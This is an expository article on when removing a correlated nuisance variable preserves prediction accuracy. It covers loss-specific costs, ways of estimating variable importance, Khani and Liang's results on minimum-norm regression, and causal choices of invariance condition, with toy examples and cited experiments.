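# When does discarding a correlated nuisance variable preserve prediction accuracy?

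## What it means to discard a variable that predicts the target

In machine learning, a nuisance variable is a quantity that helps predict the target in the training data but that the model's builders want the model to ignore. Usually they distrust the association because it may owe more to how the data were collected than to the target itself, and it may weaken or reverse once the model is in use. Chest X-rays are a standard example. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that pneumonia is correlated with image traits unrelated to the patient's body, because the diagnosis is associated with each hospital's way of taking X-rays. Neural networks easily pick up such traits. A model that ignores them should predict better at a new hospital, but it also gives up information that was useful on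 the old data. Whether it still predicts well depends on what else the input contains, how the association arose, what "discard" means, and which data the model is then used on.

### An animal and its background

Suppose a program has to name the animal in a photograph. The target, Y, is the animal, and the input, X, is everything the program receives, here the pixels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a collection in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A network can reach a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The landscape is the nuisance variable, N. The animal's shape is one of the core features, C, the parts of the input whose relation to the target people expect to last. A representation, R, is a transformation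 of X from which the model predicts Y, such as a few hundred numbers that a network computes from the pixels. Discarding N often means building an R that keeps C and removes N.

An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of X, Y and N occurs. In one country, 80% of cow pictures might show pasture, and in another, 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. This is a judgement about the world that we cannot settle with any single dataset.

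A photograph's background carries a good deal of information about the object in it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, removed the object, and trained networks on what was left. The networks classified about 40–50% of images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested newer models on backgrounds with the object painted out. Six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, out of roughly a thousand classes. When the researchers pasted objects into less and less related scenes, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least similar pairing, and it fell in all 35 models they tested. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied pictures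 from twenty fixed wildlife cameras and found that animal recognition carried over poorly to new locations, though the lighting changes there along with the background.

### Error and information

A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The risk of a model f is its average loss on a given distribution,

Risk(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E stands for the average over cases. Excess risk is the amount by which this exceeds the best achievable. Three losses recur in the literature. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so accuracy is one minus the risk. Squared loss, (f(X) − Y)², suits numerical predictions and weighs one large miss more heavily than several small ones. Log loss suits models that output probabilities. It equals −log₂ p(Y), where p(Y) is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred: 1 bit if the model gave that outcome 50%, 0.15 bits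 if it gave 90%, and 6.6 bits if it gave 1%.

Entropy is the lowest average log loss that anyone can reach without any input:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

For a fair coin it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss with the input in hand, and mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, meaning that knowledge of one leaves the odds on the other unchanged.

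Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given Y, written A ⊥ B | Y, when

P(A, B | Y) = P(A | Y) · P(B | Y).

In a collection of camel and cow photographs, those showing a hump are more likely to show sand, because humps and sand are both more common in photographs of camels. If shape does not help predict the landscape within either animal's photographs, then shape and landscape are conditionally independent given the animal, even though they are correlated overall.

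### A running example

The smallest useful example has three bits. Y is a fair coin with values +1 and −1. C agrees with Y 75% of the time, N agrees with Y 80% of the time, and C and N are independent given Y. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses two-bit inputs of this kind as an abstract version of Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. The digit (0–4 or 5–9) determines a provisional label, which a random flip changes 25% of the time. In one of the training environments, the colour, red or green, matches the final label 80% of the time. The digit's shape corresponds to C and its colour to N.

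By Bayes' rule, observing C multiplies the odds that the target equals C by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and observing N multiplies the odds that it equals N by 0.80/0.20 = 4. The two bits agree in 65% of cases, and the odds that the target equals their shared value are then 12 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of N. The best guess is therefore always N, so the best model using both bits is 80% accurate, compared with 75% for the best model using C alone.

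Adding C to a model that already has N doesn't improve accuracy, because C never changes the model's guess. It does sharpen the probabilities, raising the odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1 when the bits agree, and this lowers log loss. How much removing a variable hurts performance therefore depends on the loss.

### Why the nuisance and the target go together

We can't tell from the 80% why N agrees with Y, and the reason affects whether they will keep agreeing. Such reasons are usually represented with causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A variable's parents are the points with arrows directly into it.

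A confounder is a common cause of two variables. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". Product type then makes positive tone correlate with helpful votes, even if tone has no effect on votes. If the share of books changes between training and use, the correlation changes too.

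Selection can correlate two variables even when they have no common cause. If you toss two fair coins many times and throw away every round with two tails, a tail on one coin guarantees a head on the other in the remaining rounds, although neither coin affects the other. In the film example of Veitch and colleagues, the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts rating within the sample.

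A nuisance variable can also affect the target by changing part of the input. An enthusiastic reviewer, for example, may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may vote it helpful because of the detail. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious when, given N, the parts of the input that N does not influence contain all the input's information about Y. Otherwise, removing every effect of N also removes information with a real connection to the target.

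Correlation and causal influence can each occur without the other. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", the word "pizza" may predict a positive review because the reviewers like pizza, but replacing it with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) builds a toy grammar in which negated and plain verbs are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so "wasn't" has no correlation with sentiment even though inserting it into a sentence reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the domain.

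### Four operations under one name

The simplest way to discard an attribute of loan applicants is to delete its column from the input table. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls this fairness through unawareness and points out that the remaining inputs can contain the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such inputs redundant encodings. A variable that carries information about another is a proxy for it.

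Deleting a variable may achieve little, as the running example shows. Suppose we add a bit N′ that copies N correctly 95% of the time and has no other link to Y or C, and then delete N. N′ agrees with Y in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of cases, still more often than C does, so the most accurate model now uses N′ as its prediction. Deletion lowers accuracy by three points, and the model still depends on N almost as much as before. If the agreement between N and Y fell to 20%, this model's accuracy would be 23%.

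Real proxies can be stronger than that. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to recover a protected attribute from the other inputs. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.998 for gender in a set of chest X-rays and 0.93 for gender in Adult, a dataset about income, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all act as proxies in lending. Lenders who find such features typically remove them too, which hurts predictive performance. Sharma also warns against judging a proxy by its average correlation, because a feature that is uninformative for most people may identify a small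 group almost perfectly.

In a photograph of a cow, you can't discard the landscape by deleting a column, because the same set of pixels encodes both the landscape and the cow. Colored MNIST is an exception. Turning its images grey removes the colour, and nothing else in the picture encodes it.

**Marginal independence** requires that the prediction carry no information about N: f(X) ⊥ N, or equivalently I(f(X); N) = 0. If R meets the same condition, so does every prediction computed from R alone. Because the condition applies to the model's output rather than its inputs, proxies for N can't be used to get around it. In the fairness literature this is called demographic parity, and it would require a lender, for example, to approve the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever Y and N are correlated, because the predictions then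 equal Y and are correlated with N too.

Marginal independence requires more than ignoring N. In the running example, C agrees with N 65% of the time, so a model that uses only C still violates the condition. To satisfy it, the builders would have to degrade C as well.

**Conditional independence given the target.** The weaker requirement f(X) ⊥ N | Y lets the prediction carry information about N, but only as much as Y explains. Hardt and colleagues introduced it as equalized odds. For a yes-or-no prediction, it means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same for every value of N. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. In the running example, the model that uses C alone also satisfies it, since C and N are independent given Y. The model that follows N violates it as badly as possible, because among cases with Y = +1 it is right whenever N = +1 and wrong whenever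 N = −1.

**Counterfactual invariance.** The last operation concerns individual cases. X(n) is the input that would have arisen if N had taken the value n and all else had stayed fixed, such as the same cow in the same pose, but on sand. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, for all values n and n′, f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) with probability one. When N is a protected attribute, this condition becomes counterfactual fairness.

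No table of frequencies can establish this property. Suppose the input also reveals a fair coin S, unrelated to Y and N, and a model outputs the product N × S. Its output is +1 half the time whatever N and Y are, so it satisfies both marginal and conditional independence, but changing N would always reverse the prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) makes the general point that, for a predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can choose a causal story that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance implies one of the two independence conditions in the causal settings they study, and which one depends on how the data arose. Satisfying either condition does not imply counterfactual invariance. Image researchers have an advantage over most because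 they can cut out an animal, paste it onto another background and see what the model does.

### Where the question came from

Three fields approached this problem differently. In domain adaptation, where a model is trained on one source of data and used on another, a common strategy was to look for a representation with the same distribution in both. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the distribution of the real causes of the target may differ between sources. Fairness research started with protected attributes. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) lists redlining, the denial of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, as discrimination by redundant encoding, and in 2013 Zemel and colleagues tried to learn representations that were independent of the protected attribute but kept as much other information as possible. The causal tradition is older, and Eisenstein traces the idea of a spurious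 correlation as one without a direct causal explanation to Simon in 1954. Later work on invariant prediction looked for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same in every environment.

### Two questions about accuracy

A model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution often differs from its accuracy on data in which the link between N and Y has changed. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest over the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%. Xiao and colleagues found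 that a network trained on randomly swapped backgrounds beat its ordinary counterpart by 17.3 points on images with swapped backgrounds but did worse on the original photographs.

Puli and colleagues give this kind of change a precise form. Every distribution in their family factors as

P(Y) · P(N | Y) · P(X | N, Y),

and only the middle term differs from one member to the next. In the running example that means a single number, q, the rate at which N agrees with Y. Training data have q = 0.80. The model that follows N scores q wherever it goes. The model that uses C alone stays at 75%, because nothing about C has changed. They break even at q = 0.75. At q = 0.2 the scores are 20% and 75%.

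So discarding N lowers accuracy by five points if the agreement between N and Y stays the same, and raises it if the agreement drops by more than five points. If the future q is uncertain, its average is enough to compare expected accuracy, because the accuracy of the model that follows N increases linearly with q. Discarding N gives higher expected accuracy if that average is below 0.75. It gives higher worst-group accuracy regardless of q, because the model that follows N is always wrong when N and Y disagree, while the model that uses C is right 75% of the time in every group.

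All of this depends on C staying 75% accurate, which is an assumption about the world. It also assumes that nobody notices the change and refits the model. At q = 0.2 the nuisance is as informative as it was in training, so a model refitted to the new data would score 80% by predicting the opposite of N.

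## Measuring what the variable adds before removing it

Before removing a nuisance variable N, a model's builders can measure how much it improves prediction on data like the training data. Removing N gives up that improvement in exchange for protection against a change in its link with the target. If N adds almost nothing, they lose little by removing it, even if the link never changes. The trade-off is easiest to analyse when the full model predicts from C and N and the reduced model predicts from C alone. Methods that force the prediction to be independent of N can lose more accuracy, because they may have to degrade C as well.

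### The cost under three losses

The increase in risk from removing N is the lowest risk achievable with C alone minus the lowest risk achievable with both C and N. It is never negative, because a model that receives N can still make predictions that don't depend on it. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) derives this difference for log loss and squared loss.

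A model's average log loss exceeds the conditional entropy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they are equal. The best model therefore outputs the true probabilities, and removing N costs

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, N) = I(Y; N | C).

This is the conditional mutual information, the information N adds about Y when we already know C. It is zero exactly when Y and N are independent given C.

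In the running example, C agrees with Y 75% of the time, so H(Y | C) is the entropy of a 75–25 split, 0.81 bits. Given both C and N, the odds on the more likely value of Y are 12 to 1 in the 65% of cases where C and N agree (an entropy of 0.39 bits) and 4 to 3 in the other 35% (0.99 bits). The average is 0.60 bits, so removing N increases uncertainty about Y by 0.21 bits per case.

Under squared loss the best prediction is the conditional mean. The error of the reduced model is Y − E[Y | C], which we can split into Y − E[Y | C, N] and E[Y | C, N] − E[Y | C]. The first piece is the full model's error, and it is uncorrelated with the second, so the squares add up. The cost is what the second piece contributes:

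E[(E[Y | C, N] − E[Y | C])²].

Removing N raises the mean squared error by the average squared difference between the predictions of the best model that uses both C and N and the best model that uses C alone. In linear regression, this increase equals the variance that C leaves unexplained multiplied by the partial R² of N, which is the share of that variance that N can explain. In the running example, C leaves a variance of 0.75 unexplained and the partial R² is 0.30, so removing N raises the error by about 0.22.

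Removing N does not increase expected squared loss if the mean of Y does not depend on N once C is known. This condition is weaker than independence of Y and N given C. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one variable sets the target's mean and another sets only its spread. Removing the second variable leaves squared loss unchanged but increases log loss, because accurate probabilities depend on the spread as well as the mean.

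Under 0/1 loss the best model guesses the most probable outcome, so the cost is

E[max P(y | C, N)] − E[max P(y | C)],

where each maximum is over the possible outcomes y. This is zero if N never changes the best decision, however much it changes the probabilities. In the running example N does change the decision, which is why removal costs five points of accuracy.

Now suppose that C agrees with Y 85% of the time and N still agrees with Y 80% of the time. When C and N disagree, the odds are 17 to 12 in favour of C. The best guess is therefore C whether or not we know N, so removing N doesn't reduce accuracy. It does lose 0.15 bits of information about Y, because the guess is right 96% of the time when N agrees with C but only 59% of the time when it doesn't, and without N we can't distinguish these cases.

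| Loss | Cost of removing N | Zero when | C agrees 75% | C agrees 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | I(Y; N given C) | Y and N are independent given C | 0.21 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Squared loss | mean squared gap between the two best predictions | N never moves the mean of Y given C | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0/1 loss | drop in the best accuracy | N never changes the best decision | 5 points | 0 points |

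The correlation between N and Y is a poor guide to any of these numbers. Ewald and colleagues give two extreme cases. In one, the target is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but removing either one reduces accuracy from perfect to chance. In the other, the target equals one variable, and a second variable is a noisy copy of the first. The copy is strongly correlated with the target, but removing it does not reduce accuracy.

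### Estimating the cost from data

The true probabilities are unknown, so builders train two models, one with N and one without, and compare them on held-out cases. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, worked out the statistics of this comparison for R², accuracy, AUC and a rescaled log loss. They define a variable's importance as the drop in the best achievable performance when the model can't use it, so importance is a property of the population and not of any particular algorithm. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) starts from the same definition.

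Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them, scores both on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. Scoring on the training data instead can be badly misleading. Ewald and colleagues point to experiments in which random noise variables looked important when scored that way.

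Neither fitted model will be quite the best possible, but Williamson and colleagues show that in large samples these imperfections don't obscure the difference in performance. Each model approximates an optimum, and small departures from an optimum change performance very little. A fitting error of size ε changes performance by an amount of order ε², so the change becomes negligible if ε shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. When performance is measured by accuracy, the result also requires that few cases have a probability near 50%, where a slight error in the estimate can reverse the guess.

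In moderate samples, imperfections in the fitted models can still dominate the estimate. The estimated increase in error from removing the variable equals the true increase, plus the excess risk of the reduced model, minus the excess risk of the full model, plus sampling noise. The estimate can even be negative if the full model is harder to train. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves a decomposition of this kind for SAGE, a score that averages a variable's contribution over all subsets of the other inputs, and finds that the excess risks are the main source of error. It recommends averaging models rather than their importance scores.

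The sampling noise is easier to handle. For each held-out case, we record whether each model was right (1) or wrong (0) and subtract the reduced model's score from the full model's. In the running example, exactly one of the two is right in 35% of cases, so the differences have a standard deviation of 0.59. With 1,000 held-out cases, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points on either side of the 5-point estimate. With 10,000, it extends about 1.2 points. Scoring both models on the same cases narrows the interval when they tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes cancel.

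The usual interval fails when removing N causes no true loss of accuracy, which is the case that matters most to anyone hoping to discard it. The best models with and without N then coincide, so the estimated loss and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio has no dependable distribution. Williamson and colleagues avoid this by estimating the two models' performance on separate halves of the data, but this widens the interval. In the running example, splitting 1,000 cases this way gives an interval of about 5.2 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to rule out a loss of zero. They also suggest testing whether the loss exceeds a threshold that matters in practice, since a large enough sample will make even a trivial loss statistically significant. This test is usually more useful for a nuisance variable. A builder who would accept a loss of one point can check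 whether the data are compatible with a larger one.

A faster procedure shuffles the values of N among the held-out cases and measures how much worse the existing model does, without retraining it. This shows how heavily that model depends on N, which can differ from the accuracy lost by removing N and retraining. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical variables, both unrelated to the target, and a model that predicts their difference. The prediction is always zero, which happens to be optimal. Shuffling one of the variables raises the squared error from 1 to 3, although deleting it and retraining would not increase the error. The two procedures also ranked the variables differently for a random forest that Ewald and colleagues trained on real data from 731 days of bicycle rentals.

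Another approach is to test directly whether Y and N are independent given C. If C takes only a few values, the analyst can simply test for independence at each one. If C is continuous, hardly any two cases share a value, so the test has to assume something about how smoothly the distribution changes with C. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that some assumption is necessary, because any test that keeps its false alarm rate below a chosen level for every continuous distribution also has no more than that chance of detecting real dependence.

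*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a number C whose thirtieth decimal digit affects two other variables. Each variable is that digit plus its own noise, so the two are independent given C, but they look strongly dependent to anyone who doesn't know which digit to look at. He and colleagues trace the false alarms of a popular family of tests to a more ordinary version of the same problem, errors in the regressions that estimate how each variable depends on C. They also find that tuning such a test to detect dependence better tends to produce more false alarms.

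The test proposed in the 2018 paper predicts Y from C and N from C, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is simple, but it depends on the quality of both predictions and can miss dependence that is nonlinear or changes sign across values of C. A significant correlation may therefore only mean that the predictions from C were poor, and the lack of one doesn't establish that removing N preserves accuracy. Unlike the paired models, the test also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing N.

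### When a redundant variable still matters

In the digit example, let one of the two variables be the target and the other the nuisance, N. Given C, N adds nothing, so every formula above gives zero loss from discarding it. But no realistic model will find the thirtieth digit. If the noise terms have variance 1, a model that can't read the digit has a squared error of 9.25 without N, and a straight-line fit on N reduces it to about 1.9. The formulas don't reflect this difference because they compare the best possible models rather than the ones we manage to train.

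A shortage of training examples can have the same effect with no hidden digits at all. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, set up a problem that looks as favourable to removal as possible. The core features C are a list of d numbers, and they determine both the target and the nuisance exactly:

Y = θᵀC and N = βᵀC,

where θ and β are fixed lists of weights and θᵀC means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. There is no noise, so N adds no information about Y. Deleting N also leaves C intact. In an account of the work for the Stanford AI Lab, these are the two familiar explanations for a loss of accuracy after removal: core features that are too noisy to do the job alone, and removal that damages them. The setting excludes both.

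There are still fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure has to select one. Khani and Liang assume that it selects the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, because gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, does this in some settings.

Their smallest example has two core features, with

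Y = 2C₁ + 2C₂ and N = C₁ + αC₂,

and a single training case: C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0, so N = 1 and Y = 2. Without N, the minimum-norm solution puts weight 2 on C₁ and 0 on C₂, since the training data give no reason to use C₂. The sum of squares is 4. With N available, the model can split the work by putting weight 1 on C₁ and weight 1 on N. That fits the case equally well, and the sum of squares is only 2.

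Since N = C₁ + αC₂, the full model in effect predicts 2C₁ + αC₂, which puts a weight of α on C₂, a feature that never varied in training. The correct weight is 2 and the reduced model uses 0, so the full model is more accurate on new data whenever α is between 0 and 4. At α = 2 the full model is exactly right, and removing N introduces error even though N is completely redundant. At α = −1 or α = 5, the full model's squared error is 9/4 times the reduced model's.

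The general result needs some notation. Let Π be the matrix that projects a list of weights onto the directions in which the training data vary, and I − Π the matrix that projects onto the directions they miss. The minimum-norm full model puts on N the weight

w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

This is large when θ and β point the same way within the directions seen in training. Both models are perfect in those directions, so any error comes from the unseen ones. If Σ = E[CCᵀ] describes how the features vary in the test data, define

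A = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ and B = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β.

A measures how far the target and the nuisance move together in the unseen directions, and B how much the nuisance moves there. The risk of the full model minus the risk of the reduced model works out as w²B − 2wA. Proposition 1 follows: removing N increases the error if and only if

sign(βᵀΠθ) = sign(A) and |w| < 2|A| / B.

The ratio A/B is the weight on N that would be best in the unseen directions, but training fits w using only the seen directions. Removing N replaces w with zero, which hurts accuracy when w is closer to A/B than zero is. In the two-feature example, w is 1 and A/B is 2/α, so we again find that removal hurts when α is between 0 and 4.

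Because A and B depend on Σ, one removal can help some groups and hurt others. Khani and Liang add a third feature, with Y = 2C₁ + 2C₂ + 2C₃ and N = C₁ + 2C₂ − 2C₃, and again train on a single case in which only C₁ differs from zero. The full model's effective weights are 2, 2 and −2, against 2, 0 and 0 for the reduced model. Removing N therefore hurts people who differ mainly in C₂ and helps people who differ mainly in C₃. (The paper's discussion of this example interchanges the two features.)

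Checking in advance that N and Y depend on entirely different features does not rule out harm from removing N. Suppose Y = C₁ + C₃ and N = C₂ + C₄, and the one training case has C₁ = C₂ = 1 and the rest zero. Y and N are both 1, and the minimum-norm full model puts weight 1/3 on each of C₁, C₂ and N. On a test case with C₃ = C₄ = 1 and the others zero, Y is 1, the full model predicts 1/3 and the reduced model predicts 0, so removal hurts. If C₄ is −1 instead, Y is still 1 but the full model predicts −1/3, so removal helps. Khani and Liang prove a general result: with at least four features and few enough examples, for any θ and β that aren't multiples of each other, there is a training set with two test sets such that removal helps on one and hurts on the other. If β is a multiple of θ, the full model is never worse.

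Balancing the data doesn't settle the matter either. In toxic-comment detection, for example, developers may add comments until each identity term appears equally often in toxic and harmless ones, so that N and Y are independent. But w depends on the core features of the training cases as well as on their N and Y values, and so does the error on new cases. In one of Khani and Liang's examples,

Y = C₁ + C₃ and N = C₁ + C₂ − C₃ − C₄,

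and the training cases are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The nuisance is 1 in both, so it has no association with the target, which is 1 and then 0. The full model still gives N a weight of 1/3. On the test cases (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), which have the same values of N and Y as the training cases, its total squared error is 1.9, and the reduced model's is 1. We can reverse the result without touching N or Y. On (0, −2, 1, −4) and (0, 1, 0, 0) the full model is exactly right and the reduced model's error is again 1. No statistic computed from N and Y alone can tell these situations apart.

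When two nuisance variables both help to keep a model's weights small, removing one also makes the model depend more on the other. In Khani and Liang's example with two nuisance variables, the weight on the remaining one rises from 2/3 to 1.

### Experiments and a remedy

Khani and Liang also tested neural networks and text classifiers, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the target was whether the person wears lipstick, and the nuisance was a yes-or-no entry for earrings, supplied alongside the pixels. Among people with earrings, those wearing lipstick outnumbered those without it by almost five to one. The researchers trained a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs, tested it on 10,000, and averaged 50 runs. Removing the earrings entry lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy within the groups changed much more.

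| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings entry | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the earrings variable lowered average accuracy by one point, but it raised accuracy by almost 26 points for the smallest group and lowered it by 11 for people who wear both. The full model was also fragile, with accuracy falling to 66.7% when the researchers set the earrings entry to whichever value was worse for each photograph. In a further test, the model could also use hair colour, and removing it lowered accuracy in the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%. This is consistent with the theory that removing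 one nuisance variable shifts weight to another.

In toxic-comment classification, the nuisance was 17 identity terms such as "gay", "Chinese" and "young", and the reduced model received a neutral token in their place. With 500 labelled comments, overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the largest gap in accuracy between terms dropped from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among harmless ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on the toxic ones and rising by 19 on the harmless ones.

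These experiments don't isolate the effect in the theorem, because on real data N may carry information that the rest of the input lacks. Khani and Liang concede this for the comments, since some are toxic only when aimed at particular groups, and some labels are biased, such as a toxic label on a comment saying that a user is gay. In a third experiment, which gives better evidence, they joined pairs of handwritten digits and trained a model to predict the left digit. The nuisance variable was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's label 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled pairs, removing the nuisance variable lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the gap shrank as they added training data.

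Anyone comparing models with and without N can make the same check by varying the training size. At a single size, the gap between the models reflects both the information N adds and the effect of having too few examples. If the gap closes as the training set grows, most of it was due to the shortage of examples. If it levels off above zero, the remaining gap estimates the loss in accuracy from removing N that appears in the formulas.

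Khani and Liang's remedy is a form of self-training that needs extra unlabelled cases, in which the builders know C and N but not the target. The builders train the full model, use it to label the extra cases, and then train a model without N on both the real and the generated labels. In the linear setting, with more independent unlabelled cases than features, the final model's predictions match the full model's exactly. In the two-feature example, the unlabelled cases show how N varies with C₂, and the final model learns the weight α on C₂ directly. Because it doesn't use N, changing N while C stays the same can't affect its predictions.

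Self-training guarantees only that the final model matches the full one, so it copies any errors in the full model's weights in the unseen directions. Still, with 50,000 unlabelled photographs, it recovered most of the lost accuracy on CelebA and kept nearly all of the gain for the earrings-only group. On the digit pairs it recovered the full 92.7% accuracy. On the comments it reached 89.6%, recovering about half of the loss. Khani and Liang think part of the rest can't be recovered because the identity terms were informative about the labels.

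### What later work found

Khani and Liang's theorem covers noiseless data with fewer examples than features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, add noise and study ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In both papers, the target depends only on the core features. With no penalty and enough examples, linear regression on average learns no dependence on the nuisance. A penalty often lowers the error on new data from the training distribution, but it also makes the model use the nuisance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance on the nuisance is positive and increases with the penalty.

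A redundant variable can reduce the error of a penalized model by partly undoing the shrinkage. Suppose Y = C, where C has variance 1, and the penalty is 0.5 times the sum of squared weights. With C alone, the best weight is 0.67 and the squared error is 0.11. If N is an exact copy of C, the best weights are 0.4 each, which total 0.8, and the error falls to 0.04. But if N later becomes independent of C while keeping the same variance, the error of the model that uses both rises to 0.52, while the error of the model that uses only C stays at 0.11.

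Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on the nuisance by replacing the foreground with an unrelated one, such as a boat with a truck, and checking how closely the model's output still follows the original label. With outputs and targets scaled to variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 on this test implies a squared error of at least 0.27 on data where foreground and background are independent. In experiments with photographs of boats and trucks, backgrounds that were easier to learn led to more reliance and lower error on ordinary test data. A redundant nuisance can therefore improve predictions, but only while the correlation holds.

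They also connect this to large models, since a model with many more parameters than examples, built from fixed random features, behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty, even if its builders set none. This helps explain why the neural networks in their experiments relied on the nuisance even with almost no regularisation, while plain linear regression did not.

Other work finds reliance on redundant variables outside the minimum-norm setting. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds it in models with a perfect stable feature and no surplus parameters. It attributes the effect to training with log loss, which favours the widest possible margin between the decision boundary and the training cases, even when achieving that margin means using the nuisance variable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds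 the same reliance under squared loss, even when the margin is controlled, and concludes that the preference for wide margins can't be the only cause. In the experiments of *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), nonlinear models were more biased towards shortcuts than linear ones, and depth increased the bias.

A redundant nuisance can also interfere with learning C. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks learn a simple nuisance first, which slows their learning of the core features, and that they retain the nuisance after learning those features. So when training is short, removing N might raise accuracy even on data where the correlation hasn't changed.

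## Choosing which independence to require from how the data arose

When the input is a text or a photograph, builders can't just delete N, so they must constrain the model's predictions instead. The two conditions they can check in data, marginal independence and conditional independence given the target, often conflict, as in the running example. Veitch and colleagues choose between them by starting from counterfactual invariance, which nobody can observe directly, and deriving which independence it implies for a given causal graph.

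### Three parts of the input

The theory splits X into three parts by cause and effect. The N-free part is whatever N does not influence. The Y-free part has no causal link to Y, although N may influence it. The mixed part has a causal link to both. Suppose Y is the number of "helpful" votes for a product review and N is the positive tone of the text. The topic might belong to the N-free part, and cheerful adjectives that don't sway any reader might belong to the Y-free part. Extra detail that reviewers add out of enthusiasm and readers reward with votes belongs to the mixed part. Using the theory does not require locating these parts in the text.

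Veitch and colleagues prove that, at least for discrete N, a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the N-free part. Ordinary training doesn't restrict a model to that part, because the Y-free part is a proxy for N.

### Two directions of causation

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so predicting votes from text is causal prediction, where the input causes the target. Reviewers usually write the text to explain an opinion they already hold, so predicting star ratings from text is anti-causal. In both cases N influences the text, and a confounder or a selection effect may also connect N with Y.

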